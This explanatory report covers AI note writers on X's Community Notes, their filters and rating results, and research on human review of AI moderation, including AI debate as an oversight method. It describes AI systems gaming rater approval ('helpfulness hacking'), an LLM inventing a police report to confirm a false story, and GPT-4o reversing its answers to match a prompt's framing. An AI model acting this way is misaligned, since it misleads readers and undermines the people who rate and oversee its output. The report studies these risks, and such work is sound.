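The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings. If the effect were the same as adding five ratings that each implied a score of 0, note B would score 0.5 × n/(n + 5) after n ratings. That is 0.33 after ten ratings, which is too low to pass, and 0.45 after 50. A good note can therefore fail because too few people have rated it.

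### From a user's request to a proposed note

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked in June 2026. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also operates the largest AI note writer, the Community Writer.

Outside developers can also build AI note writers, but each writer must first submit 50 test notes, which raters do not see. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. Another model, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the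 5th percentile. Software runs all these checks, and none of them tests whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating and 19 were still active.

After admission, an AI writer's daily quota depends on how raters judge its notes. The main measure is its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by its total notes, usually excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters found eight of a writer's last ten decided notes Not Helpful, its quota falls to two notes a day. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4% (10.4% Helpful minus 9.0% Not Helpful), which would allow an AI writer five notes a day.

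AI writers can only write notes on posts from four feeds, which X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as users asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000, and a single sign of doubt is enough to include a post. Posts reach the largest feed at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten for the smallest, but a smaller share of them need a note. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds.

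The Community Writer handles these posts in a series of steps:

| Step | What happens | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Users ask for a note or question the post | People |
| Choose posts | The Notable Post Model predicts which posts will get a Helpful note | A model trained on which earlier posts got one |
| Draft | Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each, or decline | A general model with detailed instructions, and CN Grok, which had extra training on notes people found helpful |
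| Pick a draft | ClaimOpinion selects the best draft from each version | A model trained on past ratings and verdicts |
| Reject: likely verdict | The Helpfulness Rejector predicts whether the note will reach Helpful status | A version of Grok trained on Community Notes data |
| Reject: past mistakes | Another model compares the note with up to 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures | A model that follows instructions and sees past verdicts |
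| Reject: weak sources | For posts with images or video, another model compares the post with screenshots of the cited pages | A model that follows instructions, without using ratings |
| Revise | The writer tries again after one hour and three hours if the first note has not succeeded | A model that follows instructions and passes only meaningful changes |
| Delete | Once a note has three ratings, the Deletion Model estimates every minute whether it can still succeed | A model trained on how early ratings relate to final verdicts |
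| Show | X displays the note to everyone | Raters, through the bridging algorithm |

Most steps between the request and the final verdict depend on predictions of what raters will approve. The writing models research the post, and the screenshot check compares the note with its sources. The Helpfulness Rejector can also search the web, but it is meant to predict the raters' verdict rather than establish whether the note is true.

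The steps before rating remove far more posts than raters do. Over four weeks in June, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model passed 116,649 of them, Grok drafted notes on 76,787, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981. Raters could therefore judge the Community Writer's notes on only 1.3% of the feed, and 946 posts ended up with a Helpful note from it. The Notable Post Model also removed some posts on which people had written a Helpful note. The largest feed included 73.4% of such posts, but only 55.8% got past the model.

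### Half of the notes that readers see

During those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes. Its notes received 55% of the views of Helpful notes but used 22% of contributors' ratings. All other writers together used nearly four times as many ratings per Helpful note. This difference is partly due to the Deletion Model, since a deleted note stops collecting ratings.

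Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues infer that when no human proposed a note, human contributors had seen the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86.0% between September 2025, before X had admitted any AI writers, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them at the end of that period, everyone else together wrote about 89% of the September 2025 total (0.48 × 1.86). AI therefore seems to have added many notes while human output fell, perhaps because some contributors found that an AI writer had already written a note on the post.

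The news site Indicator had already reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Some of those accounts almost certainly belong to the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, which uses several accounts. Indicator's 50.3% therefore shouldn't be added to the Community Writer's 52%, and the eight accounts may have fewer than eight independent operators. SpaceXAI publishes a list of the Community Writer's accounts with its code, so researchers can measure the overlap exactly.

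Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But by June, at least, the largest operator was X, which runs the programme. The growth was very fast. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) that eight AI accounts were writing only 5–10% of visible notes each day in the autumn of 2025.

### Do raters prefer the AI notes?

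Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

In the raw comparison, 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, against 18.02% of the human notes. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. The algorithm pulls a note's score closer to zero when it has fewer ratings, so this held back the AI notes more.

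Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings, which do not depend on how many other ratings a note received. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly as much. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A note needs support from both sides to be shown, so a large advantage on one side improves its chances less than the average suggests.

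Recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post left 13,721 ratings. AI notes then had an average score of 0.21, against 0.18 for human notes. In this analysis, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have reached Helpful status, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties.

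Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and complained less often of bias, argument or speculation. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect at similar rates (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes' advantage seems to lie in their tone and sourcing, with no sign that raters found them more accurate.

The AI writer's clearest weakness was that it corrected posts that needed no correction. Raters ticked "not needed" in an average of 36.6% of "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 25.7% on human notes. The writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally, even though its instructions told it to consider the author and how readers had reacted. Milli and colleagues' machines had the same problem when their models left something out, and here the raters supplied what was missing.

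R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 24 AI accounts active over a longer period, from September 2025 to March 2026. These accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. In this study, AI notes reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes (18.0% against 8.9%). Among notes that received a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes Helpful. Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note was not needed. One AI note correctly gave the origin of a character in a meme but treated the post as serious when it was a joke.

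The two studies' results differ mainly because they compare AI notes with different human notes. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI writer had also chosen. Other users had already flagged these posts, so many people had probably seen them and a note had a better chance of getting enough ratings. R Street counted every human note, however obscure the post. These included notes saying that a post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot submit and which made up 17.6% of human notes. As a result, the human success rate is twice as high in Li and Bakker's study as in R Street's.

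Li and Bakker's figures allow a rough version of R Street's comparison using AI and human notes on the same posts. Among notes with a verdict, about 92% of the AI notes and 81% of the human ones were rated Helpful, a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 20 in R Street's data. This suggests that a good part of R Street's gap comes from which posts people and AI writers choose, though Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer.

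### When people help to revise the note

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let people influence a note before its final rating. An experienced note writer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions produced for 10,600 posts up to 5 May.

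About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and another 21% were about whether the post needed a note. The software decides which suggestions to use. It adopted 37.7% of those that criticised sources and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. It also rarely acted on the 4.8% of suggestions that objected to using AI for notes.

The last version of a note scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with more versions improved more. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful, but some of the improvement may be due to chance. Grok is more likely to replace a note that raters have found Not Helpful, so the revised notes include some whose first scores were low partly by chance. These would tend to score higher the next time even without a real improvement.

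Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. X counts each version as a new note, which lowers the figure for Collaborative Notes. But even if every Helpful version had been on a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received a Helpful note.

The feedback seems to have improved the notes but not solved the shortage of ratings. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one, even though De and colleagues counted raters across all versions of a Collaborative Note. A note usually needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status, and ratings do not carry over from one version to the next. Only 40.9% of the first version's raters returned for the second, and 21.7% for the fifth.

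De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the earlier ratings, inviting earlier raters back, and using the responses of people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion had shifted. This could be worthwhile despite the low success rate, because 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note.

### More notes than people can rate

The same shortage affects the rest of Community Notes. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Volunteers rate the notes, and an AI writer can produce notes faster than people can read them. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, people spent about 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, including about 6,900 hours rating notes as unnecessary.

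R Street estimates that if people had rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,200 more would have reached Helpful status, roughly doubling the number of successful AI notes. The estimate assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the rated ones. It could be too high if raters skip notes that look unnecessary or unconvincing.

More ratings would not settle every undecided note, because the algorithm's filter blocks notes whose early ratings divide sharply along political lines. R Street counted about 22,500 undecided AI notes, 71.5% of the total, and only 7,040 of them were short of ratings. The filter had blocked the rest, about two-thirds. Some of the blocked notes may have been accurate, as in the Southport riots, when raters from opposing sides could not agree.

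A platform can reduce the number of ratings it needs by choosing which notes people see. R Street recommends directing raters to notes by writers whose earlier notes did well. The Community Writer already does something similar by dropping weak drafts and deleting failing notes. Both methods save time, but they also give past success more influence over which notes are seen and rated. A new writer with an accurate note on an unpopular subject would find it harder to get ten ratings.

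The Deletion Model can delete a note after only three or four ratings if it is highly confident, whereas X's own scoring generally needs at least five to find a note Not Helpful. When a note is deleted this early, the first few raters decide the outcome and later raters have no say.

### Are people still in charge?

Miller and colleagues write that "human contributors remain the core and ultimate authority" of Community Notes. Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Community Notes at X, argued for this arrangement in 2025, writing that people trust a note because of who judged it, regardless of who drafted it. If AI and human notes compete for the same raters, readers get more notes and get them sooner, and people still make the final decision. Human writers can still cover breaking news and niche subjects, or replace a poor AI note with a better one.

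Raters withhold some AI-written notes, which guards against mistakes they recognise. The Columbia Journalism Review found AI notes that claimed Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 or called him a private citizen during his second term, and raters approved none of them.

Withholding a note does not always keep it from the public. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and the note never reached Helpful status. But contributors could see the draft, and someone shared a screenshot of it. Senator Ted Cruz used the screenshot in a post he later deleted.

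Organised groups can also block accurate notes. In another article, CJR describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on a false claim by the channel's owner. The note had reached Helpful status after about three hours and lost it about a day later. Because a note needs approval from raters on both sides, one side can block a note more easily than it can get one approved.

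Raters have less influence over which posts the AI writers work on. Users' requests fill the feeds, which gives the public an initial say. The Notable Post Model then identifies posts likely to get a Helpful note. If raters usually disagree about a subject, few posts about it will get one, and a model trained on those results will probably learn to avoid the subject without any rater having voted to exclude it.

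#### A few operators

If a bug or a policy change stopped the Community Writer, readers would lose about half of the notes they now see until other writers filled the gap. Human contributors might fill some of it, but Li and colleagues warned that people could lose motivation to write once AI produced most of the notes. R Street also warns that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant. The bridging algorithm would block notes that one side recognised as biased, but it would not detect bias in the operators' choice of subjects.

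This is more serious because SpaceXAI sets the quotas, the feeds and the scoring rules while also running the largest competitor for raters' attention. As a precaution, the Community Writer gets its posts through the same public interface and under the same quotas as outside writers, and SpaceXAI has published the code. Outsiders can check much of this, since X also publishes the notes and ratings.

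Outside developers may still be at a disadvantage. SpaceXAI gave CN Grok extra training on Community Notes data, but X forbids outside developers to use its content to train a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model on which Grok is based. Whether they could give their own models similar extra training on the public record of notes would depend on how X applied its rules.

AI writers also rely on other people's reporting. R Street found that they often cite Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, which Meta used to pay. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, AI writers will have fewer to cite. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who saw AI note writers and community notes as tools that could support their work but not replace it. The citations R Street found support that view, although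 fact-checkers have an interest in it.

#### Writing to please the raters

Li and colleagues proposed training AI writers on ratings. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, calculate the likely score and use that score as the reward in training. They recognised that such a writer could become good at producing notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking". They also worried that notes would converge on one bland, inoffensive style. CN Grok's training on what people found helpful follows the same general idea, and most of the Community Writer's filters also favour helpfulness.

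Optimising for approval does no harm if raters approve accurate notes and reject inaccurate ones, but it becomes a problem if notes can win approval by other means. In an invented example, an AI writer proposes 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong. Raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the wrong ones, so readers see 180 accurate notes and five wrong ones. The developer then trains the writer to be more convincing. It makes as many mistakes as before, but raters now approve 40% of the accurate notes and 20% of the wrong ones, so readers see 360 accurate notes and 20 wrong ones.

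| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate notes shown | 180 | 360 |
| Wrong notes shown | 5 | 20 |
| Share of proposals approved | 18.5% | 38.0% |
| Share of shown notes that are wrong | 2.7% | 5.3% |

The AI writer's hit rate has roughly doubled, which would earn it a larger quota, and it uses fewer ratings per success. It has improved by the measures that X, R Street, and Li and Bakker mainly use. But while readers get twice as many accurate notes, they also get four times as many wrong ones, all endorsed by raters from both sides.

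Nobody has shown that raters on X are approving inaccurate AI-written notes. In Li and Bakker's test, raters did not tick "incorrect" significantly more often for AI notes than for human-written ones, but this measure only catches mistakes that raters notice. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers.

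The most direct test would be for experts to check a random sample of AI notes rated Helpful, without knowing who wrote them or how raters had voted. If the share of wrong notes increased with the writers' hit rates, X could add accuracy in these audits to the formula for quotas. But X would then have to choose the experts, which it adopted Community Notes partly to avoid.

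## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer who catches many of a machine's mistakes can still make its results worse by overruling it when it is right. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right. The reviewers in this table are invented:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (out of 20) | Errors introduced (out of 80) | Right decisions at the end |
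|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Careful | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| Hasty | 12 | 16 | 76 |

The careful reviewer and the hasty one both catch 60% of the classifier's errors, but the hasty one also overrules a fifth of the classifier's correct decisions. Because the classifier makes four times as many correct decisions as errors, the platform would have made fewer mistakes with no reviewer than with the hasty one.

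As in the takedown example, the more accurate the classifier, the smaller the share of its correct decisions a reviewer can overrule before review lowers overall accuracy. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, that limit is 15% if the classifier is 80% accurate, but only about 0.6% if it is 99% accurate.

These figures give all errors equal weight. If a missed false post does one unit of harm and a wrongful removal does three, the hasty reviewer could still be worth having. Suppose all 12 corrections restore legitimate posts and all 16 new errors leave false ones up. The reviewer then prevents 36 units of harm and adds 16, although accuracy falls.

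### People and machines together

Most experiments on people working with AI report whether the AI helped the person, which is a different question from whether the person helped the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can combine different kinds of test. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

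People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person worsened performance when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review.

In one study, an AI identified 73% of bird pictures correctly and people identified 81%, but together they reached 90%. This means people corrected 17 more of the AI's errors than they introduced for every 100 pictures. In the same study, the AI was also 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were only 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Judging misinformation seems closer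 to spotting fake reviews than to identifying birds, since somebody may have written the text to deceive.

The AI in those experiments was mostly older software that could not write text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular moderation team would do.

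Giving people and machines separate parts of the task may be more promising. For example, software could search for evidence while a person decides what the platform should do about a post. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, although this finding is exploratory. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

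Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and that policies requiring them to do so have little empirical basis. He adds that such policies can do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and by making vendors and policymakers less accountable when it goes wrong.

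The EDPS similarly criticises organisations that use human review to justify deploying defective software. If a company expects reviewers to catch the errors, it has less reason to test the system properly. When a serious error gets through, the company can blame the reviewer, even if the cause was an impossible workload.

### Automation bias

Reviewers often miss errors because they trust the machine too much, and this automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

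An audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Such a high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias, since reviewers should agree with a system when it is right. But reviewers who overrule five decisions in every 100 can correct at most five errors, however many the system makes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper problem in 1983. Organisations install automatic systems because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the systems are doing it well. Bainbridge called this impossible, because the operator can't verify each calculation in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, as a fluent explanation of a false claim usually will.

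### Checking claims with an LLM

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true. One group saw only the claim, a second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claim with an explanation that GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had written after reading the same passages. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

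People with no help were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanations to 74%. Reading an explanation took about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages, so the explanations looked like a clear improvement. But they worked very differently depending on whether the model was right:

| Help given | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
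|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 87% | 35% |

The model was right on 78% of the claims, so for every 100, readers caught roughly 8 of its 22 errors and rejected about 10 of its 78 correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 74%, slightly lower than the model's.

Readers were almost equally accurate overall with the passages and with the explanations. But a reviewer who reads only the machine's explanation tends to make the same mistakes as the machine, and so provides little protection against them, while a reviewer who reads the sources makes mistakes that are partly independent of the machine's. Readers also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they noticed nothing suspicious.

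Showing both sides of the argument reduced this over-reliance, as did adding the passages to the explanation, but neither made people significantly more accurate than the passages alone did. Si and colleagues concluded that reading the sources was still more reliable, though slower.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later experiments with better models have been more encouraging. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, gave 48 people 140 questions about Chinese news and rumours. Some worked alone, while others had a web search engine, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The participants' education ranged from elementary school to a master's degree. Half the questions dated from after November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. These are the average accuracies across the four levels of education:

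| | Before November 2023 | After November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| People with web search | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| People with GPT-4o | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| People with GPT-4o and web search | 84.5% | 81.9% |

Here people with an AI's help did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than they were on their own. This is contrary to the average result in the meta-analyses. Education seems to have made a difference. On the older questions, the group with an elementary education scored 79.3% with GPT-4o's help, barely above the model's 78%, while the group with master's degrees scored 85.0%.

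The newer questions are a better guide to moderation, because reviewers mostly judge recent claims. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by seven points on these questions, and people with GPT-4o did hardly better than people with an ordinary search engine. People using GPT-4o with web search did best, but Guo and colleagues report no score for GPT-4o searching the web by itself, so it isn't clear how much the people contributed. Each combination of education and help also had only three people, so one unusually careful participant could have changed a result noticeably.

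The study also shows why some errors are hard to catch. When asked about a made-up story that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people over a land dispute, an LLM replied that the story was true, cited a police report and said the local government had confirmed the number of victims. Invented facts were the most common fault among the flawed explanations that Guo and colleagues collected from 11 models. A reviewer who checked only whether an explanation cited an authority would approve the one about the butcher, and would have to look for the police report to discover the error.

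The wording of the prompt matters too. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims on which GPT-4o had invented facts and turned each into its opposite. The model still invented facts in 93% of its answers, and in many cases it reversed its position to agree with the new claim. When they rephrased the claims as questions, the figure fell to 14%. A platform could ask "Has polling day moved?" instead of asserting that it has, with almost no extra effort.

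### Should the machine give an answer?

If explanations lead people to accept wrong answers, a platform could have the software discuss the evidence without giving a verdict. Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tried this at the University of Lübeck (*Keep talking and nobody decides*). Their 99 participants judged posts on a simulated social network with help from two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. One began by stating how likely the post was to contain misinformation. The other said there were many opinions about the post and asked how it could help.

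Participants were right 82% of the time with the chatbot that gave a recommendation and 76% of the time with the one that did not. They sent slightly more messages to the chatbot that gave no recommendation (1.29 per post, compared with 1.14), but trusted the two about equally. Mortaga and colleagues suggest that weighing more arguments may have made participants less confident, though the researchers did not measure this.

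The difference in accuracy of six percentage points was statistically significant but small, equal to about a third of a post out of the five that each person judged with each chatbot. There was no group without help. The participants had a median age of 22, and students recruited some of them from among their own contacts. The paper gives no separate results for wrong recommendations. A recommendation that is usually right will raise average accuracy even if people follow it blindly, so the experiment doesn't show whether withholding the verdict helps people catch errors.

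### Two advisers instead of one

A reviewer advised by only one AI system may never hear the best argument against its answer. AI safety researchers have proposed a remedy called "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, so that a person can judge the dispute even if the systems have more knowledge of the subject.

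In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The 68 participants were Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged a claim, took part in three rounds of discussion and judged it again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the alternative, which the researchers call consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was right about half the time. All the AI systems had reference sources.

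Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultation with one adviser. Final accuracy was thus ten percentage points higher with debate. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the figure for sceptics could be due to chance.

Those figures make debate look much more useful to one group than to the other, but it raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The single adviser accounts for most of the difference. It made sceptics five points more accurate and people with mainstream views more than seven points less accurate. For the mainstream group, the changes per 100 judgements were:

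| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Errors corrected | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Errors introduced | 22.9 | 8.6 |
| Right at the end | 56.0 | 71.1 |

Debate protected these people from being talked out of correct answers, but it did not help them fix any more of their own mistakes.

The results for the single adviser also show that people are poor at resisting a persuasive machine. When its argument supported the wrong answer, the share of participants with the right answer fell from 61% to 37%. When its argument supported the right answer, the share rose from 62% to 84%. The final shares are close to the 35% and 87% that Si and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, so the better model's wrong answers were no easier to spot.

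However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for judging debate. If people reacted in the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than the debates did. GPT-4o was just above that level on the recent questions in the Chinese study, though the claims were quite different. Debate therefore seems most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the model, as is often the case with a breaking rumour. Rahman and colleagues did not compare debate with an ordinary web search.

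They also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. With no further instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. When they gave it a human participant's demographic profile and beliefs and shared both with the debaters, it was right 78.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that AI judges could help supervise other AI systems. But a judge built on the same model as the debaters may miss the same errors they do, and a platform that relied on one would still need some way to find those errors.

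### When reviewers disagree

All these experiments used claims with a known answer. In practice, reviewers may disagree about the answer, the rule or both.

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should face "sacrifice" and "hanging". A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. According to *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers disagreed on whether it broke the rules. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that it did not, and the Oversight Board agreed.

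This case concerned incitement, not misinformation. The reviewers disagreed about what the politician's words meant and how the rule applied to them, though nobody disputed what he had said. If Meta had asked only one reviewer, the decision on the video would have depended on which one it chose. Misinformation reviewers face the same difficulty with satire and exaggeration, and must also establish the facts.

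People can agree fairly well when they have the evidence. Guo and colleagues asked pairs of trained students to classify the faults in LLM explanations by comparing the explanations with verified evidence. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers of a new rumour have no such evidence. If two people are each right 70% of the time, like the participants after a debate, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 58% of claims.

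Disagreement between reviewers can help a platform find mistakes if the platform records it. Suppose two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will disagree on 18% of posts and both be wrong on 1%. If an expert settles the disagreements correctly, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but every post needs a second review and nearly one in five needs an expert.

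This second check is called the four-eyes principle. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second sees the first decision, and those who work in parallel without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review keeps the first judgement from influencing the second, but much of the benefit is lost if both reviewers read the same misleading explanation, because they are then likely to make the same mistake.

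### Time, workload and authority

Participants in the debate experiment spent about 11 minutes on each claim. At that pace, the 58,500 flagged posts in the opening example would take 10,725 hours to review, compared with 1,950 hours at two minutes each. The EDPS reports that moderators who work for subcontractors often have only seconds to assess a post. It also cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. Results from people who had time to question two debaters may therefore be a poor guide to how a moderator with a full queue would perform.

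The work is also distressing. Moderators see graphic violence and child abuse, often without counselling. A team that handles only misinformation would see less of this material, but a false post about a war or a murder may well include graphic pictures. The EDPS considers stable contracts, fair pay and reasonable hours necessary for effective oversight.

People tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. This is a danger for an employee who monitors automatic removals, since the software acts alone only when it is very confident. A reviewer whose queue of flagged posts is 85% legitimate sees the software's mistakes constantly, and may be more likely to dismiss its warnings too quickly.

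Reviewers also need to know the language and the place. According to Vargas Penagos, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression wants platforms to involve cultural and linguistic experts in every market. Software makes mistakes that only such experts would notice. When Guo and colleagues asked LLMs about dates in the traditional Chinese calendar, even the models built for Chinese users answered only 19% of the questions correctly. Many models also interpreted "no conclusive evidence" that smartphones cause brain cancer as a claim that they do. A reviewer who saw only a translated summary would probably miss an error like that.

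The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to performance, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that provided them. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations of wrong recommendations made their choice of antidepressants less accurate. It also cites a study which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. Explanations may help people use good advice without helping them reject bad advice, which would account for some of the conflicting results.

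Even a reviewer who notices an error may not act on it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending with two AI systems, one of them designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff could stop a notice. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees approved them without proper review. A moderator whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a similar reason to agree with the software.

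### Remedies

A common suggestion is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Some radiology departments encourage doctors to do this, and the EDPS says it can reduce automation bias. It also gives an organisation a record of how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction. However, the EDPS recommends it for work that isn't urgent, and it adds time to every case.

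The debate experiment suggests that recording a judgement before hearing advice isn't enough by itself. Every participant did this, but when a single adviser then argued against a correct answer, about half of them abandoned it. Among people with mainstream views, 60% did. A platform could instead seek a second opinion when a reviewer changes their mind, although none of these studies tested that.

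Training can help if it includes examples of the machine's failures. The EDPS cites research in which operators who had seen a system go wrong during training showed less automation bias afterwards. For moderators, these examples could include jokes that the classifier mislabelled as serious claims and explanations with invented sources.

Airports also use software called Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert. It inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners have to report each one, and they learn immediately whether they caught or missed it. This gives them practice at finding weapons, which real bags almost never contain.

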